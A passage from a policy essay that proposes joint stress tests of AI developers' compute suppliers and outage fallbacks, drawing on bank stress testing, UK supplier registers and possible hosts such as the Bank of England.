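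Both regimes rely on registers of suppliers. EU financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts, and the authorities started from those registers when they chose which suppliers to designate. The UK is building its own through the Bank of England's *PS7/26* and matching FCA rules, which require financial firms to report their material arrangements with third parties. According to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*, firms must submit their registers to the FCA every year, and the rules start on 18 March 2027.

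These registers record each bank's suppliers. They could show how many banks depend on Claude, which would help a test designer identify critical users, but not how much of Claude runs in one building. Developers would have to file their own register to show that, listing each supplier, the share of capacity it provides and how long it would take to replace. They could use the banks' form with few changes.

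### What gave bank tests their force

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a set of studies Microsoft commissioned, Judge describes how the work of stress testing banks is usually divided. The regulator writes the scenario, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator runs the data through its own model. A bank that falls short usually has to keep its profits instead of paying dividends or buying back shares until it has enough capital. Banks also run their own tests, from which supervisors learn how well each bank manages risk.

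The AI industry lacks most of this. Banks report their loans in standard categories, while AI developers have no common definition of spare capacity. Central banks have models of loan losses and years of data to check them against, but nobody has a tested model of where Claude's users would go in an outage, or of how much load each rival could take before failing.

Bank supervisors also know the firms they test, because they examine them all year. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is METR's six staff inside Anthropic, but their job is to judge risks from the company's models. Whoever runs the stress test would need similar access to engineers who know how long it takes to move a service between clouds.

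The remedy used for banks is harder to copy. A developer that spends more than it earns has no dividends to hold back, and even with the cash, it might wait 12 to 18 months for new compute. A supervisor could instead require a rehearsed fallback, a limit on the load a service accepts, or a written order of priority for critical users. These are less tidy than a capital ratio, but developers could put some of them in place within weeks.

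Public money also backed the 2009 US test. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, and Judge argues that this let regulators make the test rigorous. Regulators are reluctant to publish bad news about banks unless they can contain the consequences. AI has no such backstop. If a supervisor announced that two services could not survive the loss of one site, customers might leave and attackers would learn where to strike.

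Developers could agree in advance to pause some research in an emergency and let a rival's critical users have the freed chips. Much of the industry's computing, like Anthropic's, may go to research that could wait, so this could provide spare capacity without a government having to buy a stockpile. The agreement would need contracts, compatible software and a price, and a test could show whether the freed chips would be enough.

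### Four possible hosts

| Host | What it has now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Financial authorities | Experience of two-round exercises; powers over designated suppliers | Their duty is to protect finance, not hospitals or AI safety |
| Government AI institutes | Technical staff who already test developers' models | Firms' cooperation is voluntary; little experience with contracts or lenders |
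| A new body set up by law | Nothing until a legislature acts | Slow to create; its powers would stop at the border |
| The developers jointly | Their own traffic and capacity data | Competition law; all of them would prefer a mild result |

The UK's supplier regime shows how slow the legal route can be. Parliament passed the law in 2023, the regulators finished their rules in November 2024, and the first designations came in July 2026, even though the regulators already existed. Earlier that year, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A new body for AI would also have to recruit staff.

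Developers could begin much sooner by running the test themselves, but few outsiders would trust the result. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate those securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. A testing company that developers could hire and dismiss would face the same pressure to please its clients. Banks' own stress tests are useful partly because a supervisor with no stake in the result also runs one.

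Central banks have the advantage of independence. Politicians cannot easily dismiss central bank officials for publishing an unwelcome result, and the firms being tested cannot choose a different tester. Some financial supervisors have also begun to look outside finance. In a comment written around spring 2024, Federal Financial Analytics, an American consultancy, praised Australia's prudential regulator for planning a test that would include banks' links with telecommunications and other infrastructure.

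The Bank of England is probably the best available host for a first exercise, with the UK AI Security Institute advising on the technology. The Bank has run both system-wide and operational tests, which this exercise would combine, and it already plans to use a frontier AI scenario in 2027. It could invite developers to take part with their own plans instead of observing. Its lack of legal power over them need not prevent this, since Apollo and KKR joined its private-markets exercise voluntarily.

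Developers might refuse to take part, and one refusal could badly weaken the test. If Google refused, the Bank would have to guess the plans of both a major supplier and a major rival. Most of the companies are American and many of their data centres are in the United States, so a test with binding results would need an American authority. The Federal Reserve has already added up much of the industry's financing, which would be a good start on the funding scenario, but it could not order a developer to keep spare chips.

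A financial authority would also tend to focus on harm to finance. If a shortage meant that Claude could serve a bank or an ambulance service but not both, the Bank of England's legal duties would give it a reason to care more about the bank. The health and energy ministries should therefore help decide which users count as critical.

### Should a bad result have consequences?

The first test should be exploratory, because nobody yet knows whether the measures work and firms answer more candidly when nothing is at stake. But if the results never had consequences, a developer could learn that its backup did not exist and do nothing about it.

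The UK's supplier regime falls in between. It has no pass mark, but after each annual review the regulators write to the supplier about the risks that concern them most, and the supplier's senior decision-makers have to respond with a plan. The regulators can follow up with a formal order. A test of AI developers could work the same way, with a private letter about specific faults instead of a published score.

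Some requirements could become binding early because they do not depend on uncertain estimates. In the worked example, a limit on the requests C accepts reduced unmet demand from 125 to 55 a minute and cost almost nothing. A supervisor could require such a limit without knowing how many of A's users would move to C.

Requiring C to buy extra capacity is much harder to justify. The amount depends on a guess about other companies' users, and C would be paying for a weakness at X. A supervisor could instead charge X, or charge A and B because they chose to depend on it. Bank supervisors have tried for more than a decade to settle the same question about fire sales, without success. Until it is settled, supervisors should use second-round estimates to decide where to look, and limit binding rules to what a developer can control.

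### Objections to running the test

Developers will prepare for whatever the test measures. This is partly the purpose, because a company that installs a second login system to pass has become safer. It is a problem when developers change only what is measured, for instance by keeping chips idle during the week of the test. The host can make this harder by choosing which date the test covers after that date has passed, and by changing the scenario each year. An outdated test can be worse than none, as when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing a test that their regulator had failed to update.

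A more serious objection is that the tests may make firms more alike. Federal Financial Analytics argues that the US bank tests correlate risk across the largest banks, which could make a crisis worse. If all banks adjust to the same scenario, they may end up with the same assets and blind spots. AI developers could likewise come to rely on the same suppliers. Once one company got good marks for planning to move its work to Amazon in an emergency, the others might copy it, and Amazon would not have room for them all. A joint test would at least reveal the shortage, because it adds up the claims on Amazon, whereas separate tests would pass every developer. The host should also avoid publishing a model answer.

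Competition law makes it risky for rivals to discuss spare capacity, prices and which customers they would drop, but they do not need to. Each can send its plans to the authority running the test, which compares them and tells each company only what it needs to revise its own plan. The companies would, however, have to negotiate any agreement to lend one another chips. They should get the competition authority's approval before an emergency, because they will not have time during one.

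The objection that a secret map would help attackers has no complete answer, and the ESRB expects AI to make complicated attacks cheaper and quicker. The host can reduce the danger by collecting less data. It could leave building-level data with each supplier and ask, for example, how much of a developer's capacity would survive the loss of a particular power line. Mengesha suggests publishing the scenarios more widely than the plans. Still, a determined attacker can already learn a good deal from company filings, and without a private map the defenders may know little more than the attacker.

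Passing a stress test can also create false comfort. Federal Financial Analytics notes that the Key Bridge in Baltimore had passed its structural tests before a container ship hit it in 2024 and it collapsed. Those tests had considered a terrorist attack but not a collision with a huge ship, although such accidents had happened before. A reverse stress test might have found that gap, because testers start by assuming the bridge has collapsed and then work out what could have caused it. No method finds everything, so the host should publish a list of what it did not test and should never certify a developer as safe.

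The last objection is cost, since a desktop exercise takes engineers, lawyers and finance staff at each company some weeks, and some of them are also needed for safety work. Keeping the map up to date adds a continuing cost. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, monitoring systems turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. But the exercise should cost far less than the remedies it might lead to, and it could show that some of those remedies are unnecessary.

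### What developers could do without a test

Reserve capacity is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so keeping a tenth of that capacity idle would cost about $310 million a month. During a shortage, it would also mean turning away customers every day to protect service during rare disruptions.

Sharing a reserve is cheaper, but how large it must be depends on the map of suppliers. In the worked example, the loss of X left A short of 40 requests a minute and B short of 35. If A and B relied on separate suppliers that never failed together, a shared reserve of 40 would cover either one. Because both rent from X, they need 75, and none of it can be at X. Developers who agreed on a reserve without comparing their suppliers could easily buy too little.

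Portability makes better use of existing capacity. Form3, one of the companies the Treasury designated in November, runs its payment services on several clouds at once. An AI developer that did the same for its critical users would not have to start moving them during an outage. But a large model is harder to move than a payment system, particularly between different kinds of chip.

Customers can also protect themselves. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that financial firms sort their AI suppliers by how critical each one is and how hard it would be to replace. A service that depends on a critical supplier with no good substitute would need a rehearsed fallback, such as another model, simpler software or a person. Firms would also manage how much they rely on any single provider.

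Shelby also warns that an AI service can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, which a monitor that checks only for outages won't detect. This warning applies to any switch between models. Suppose a bank moves its fraud checks from Claude to a rival and misses twice as much fraud. The fallback has failed even though the service never went down. Tests of continuity plans should therefore check the quality of the answers as well as whether the service stays up.

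Firms' fallback plans can conflict in the same way as developers' plans. If a thousand firms all name ChatGPT as the backup for Claude, they may overload it by switching at once, even though each plan looks sensible on its own. Limits on reliance on a single supplier could cause a similar problem by pushing everybody towards the same second supplier. A supervisor who collected the plans could count how many name each backup, which would already be a small part of a system-wide test.

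Timing affects the cost of all these measures. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment in December, urges American governments and businesses to build resilience into AI now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. It draws a comparison with utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A second power line or login system is cheaper to include in a data centre's design than to add once customers depend on the site.

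The study also points out that electricity grids and AI depend on each other, since grids increasingly use AI and AI needs electricity. A power failure could stop a data centre that runs software the grid operator needs to restore power. An operator that could still run the grid by hand would avoid this problem, but spare chips on the same grid would not help.

Many of these steps are worth taking even without a system-wide test. Load limits, random delays between retries and a fallback for critical users cost little compared with new data centres, and they help in almost every scenario. Large reserves and limits on concentration, however, could cost billions of dollars or move the danger somewhere else, so governments should see the results of a joint exercise before requiring either.
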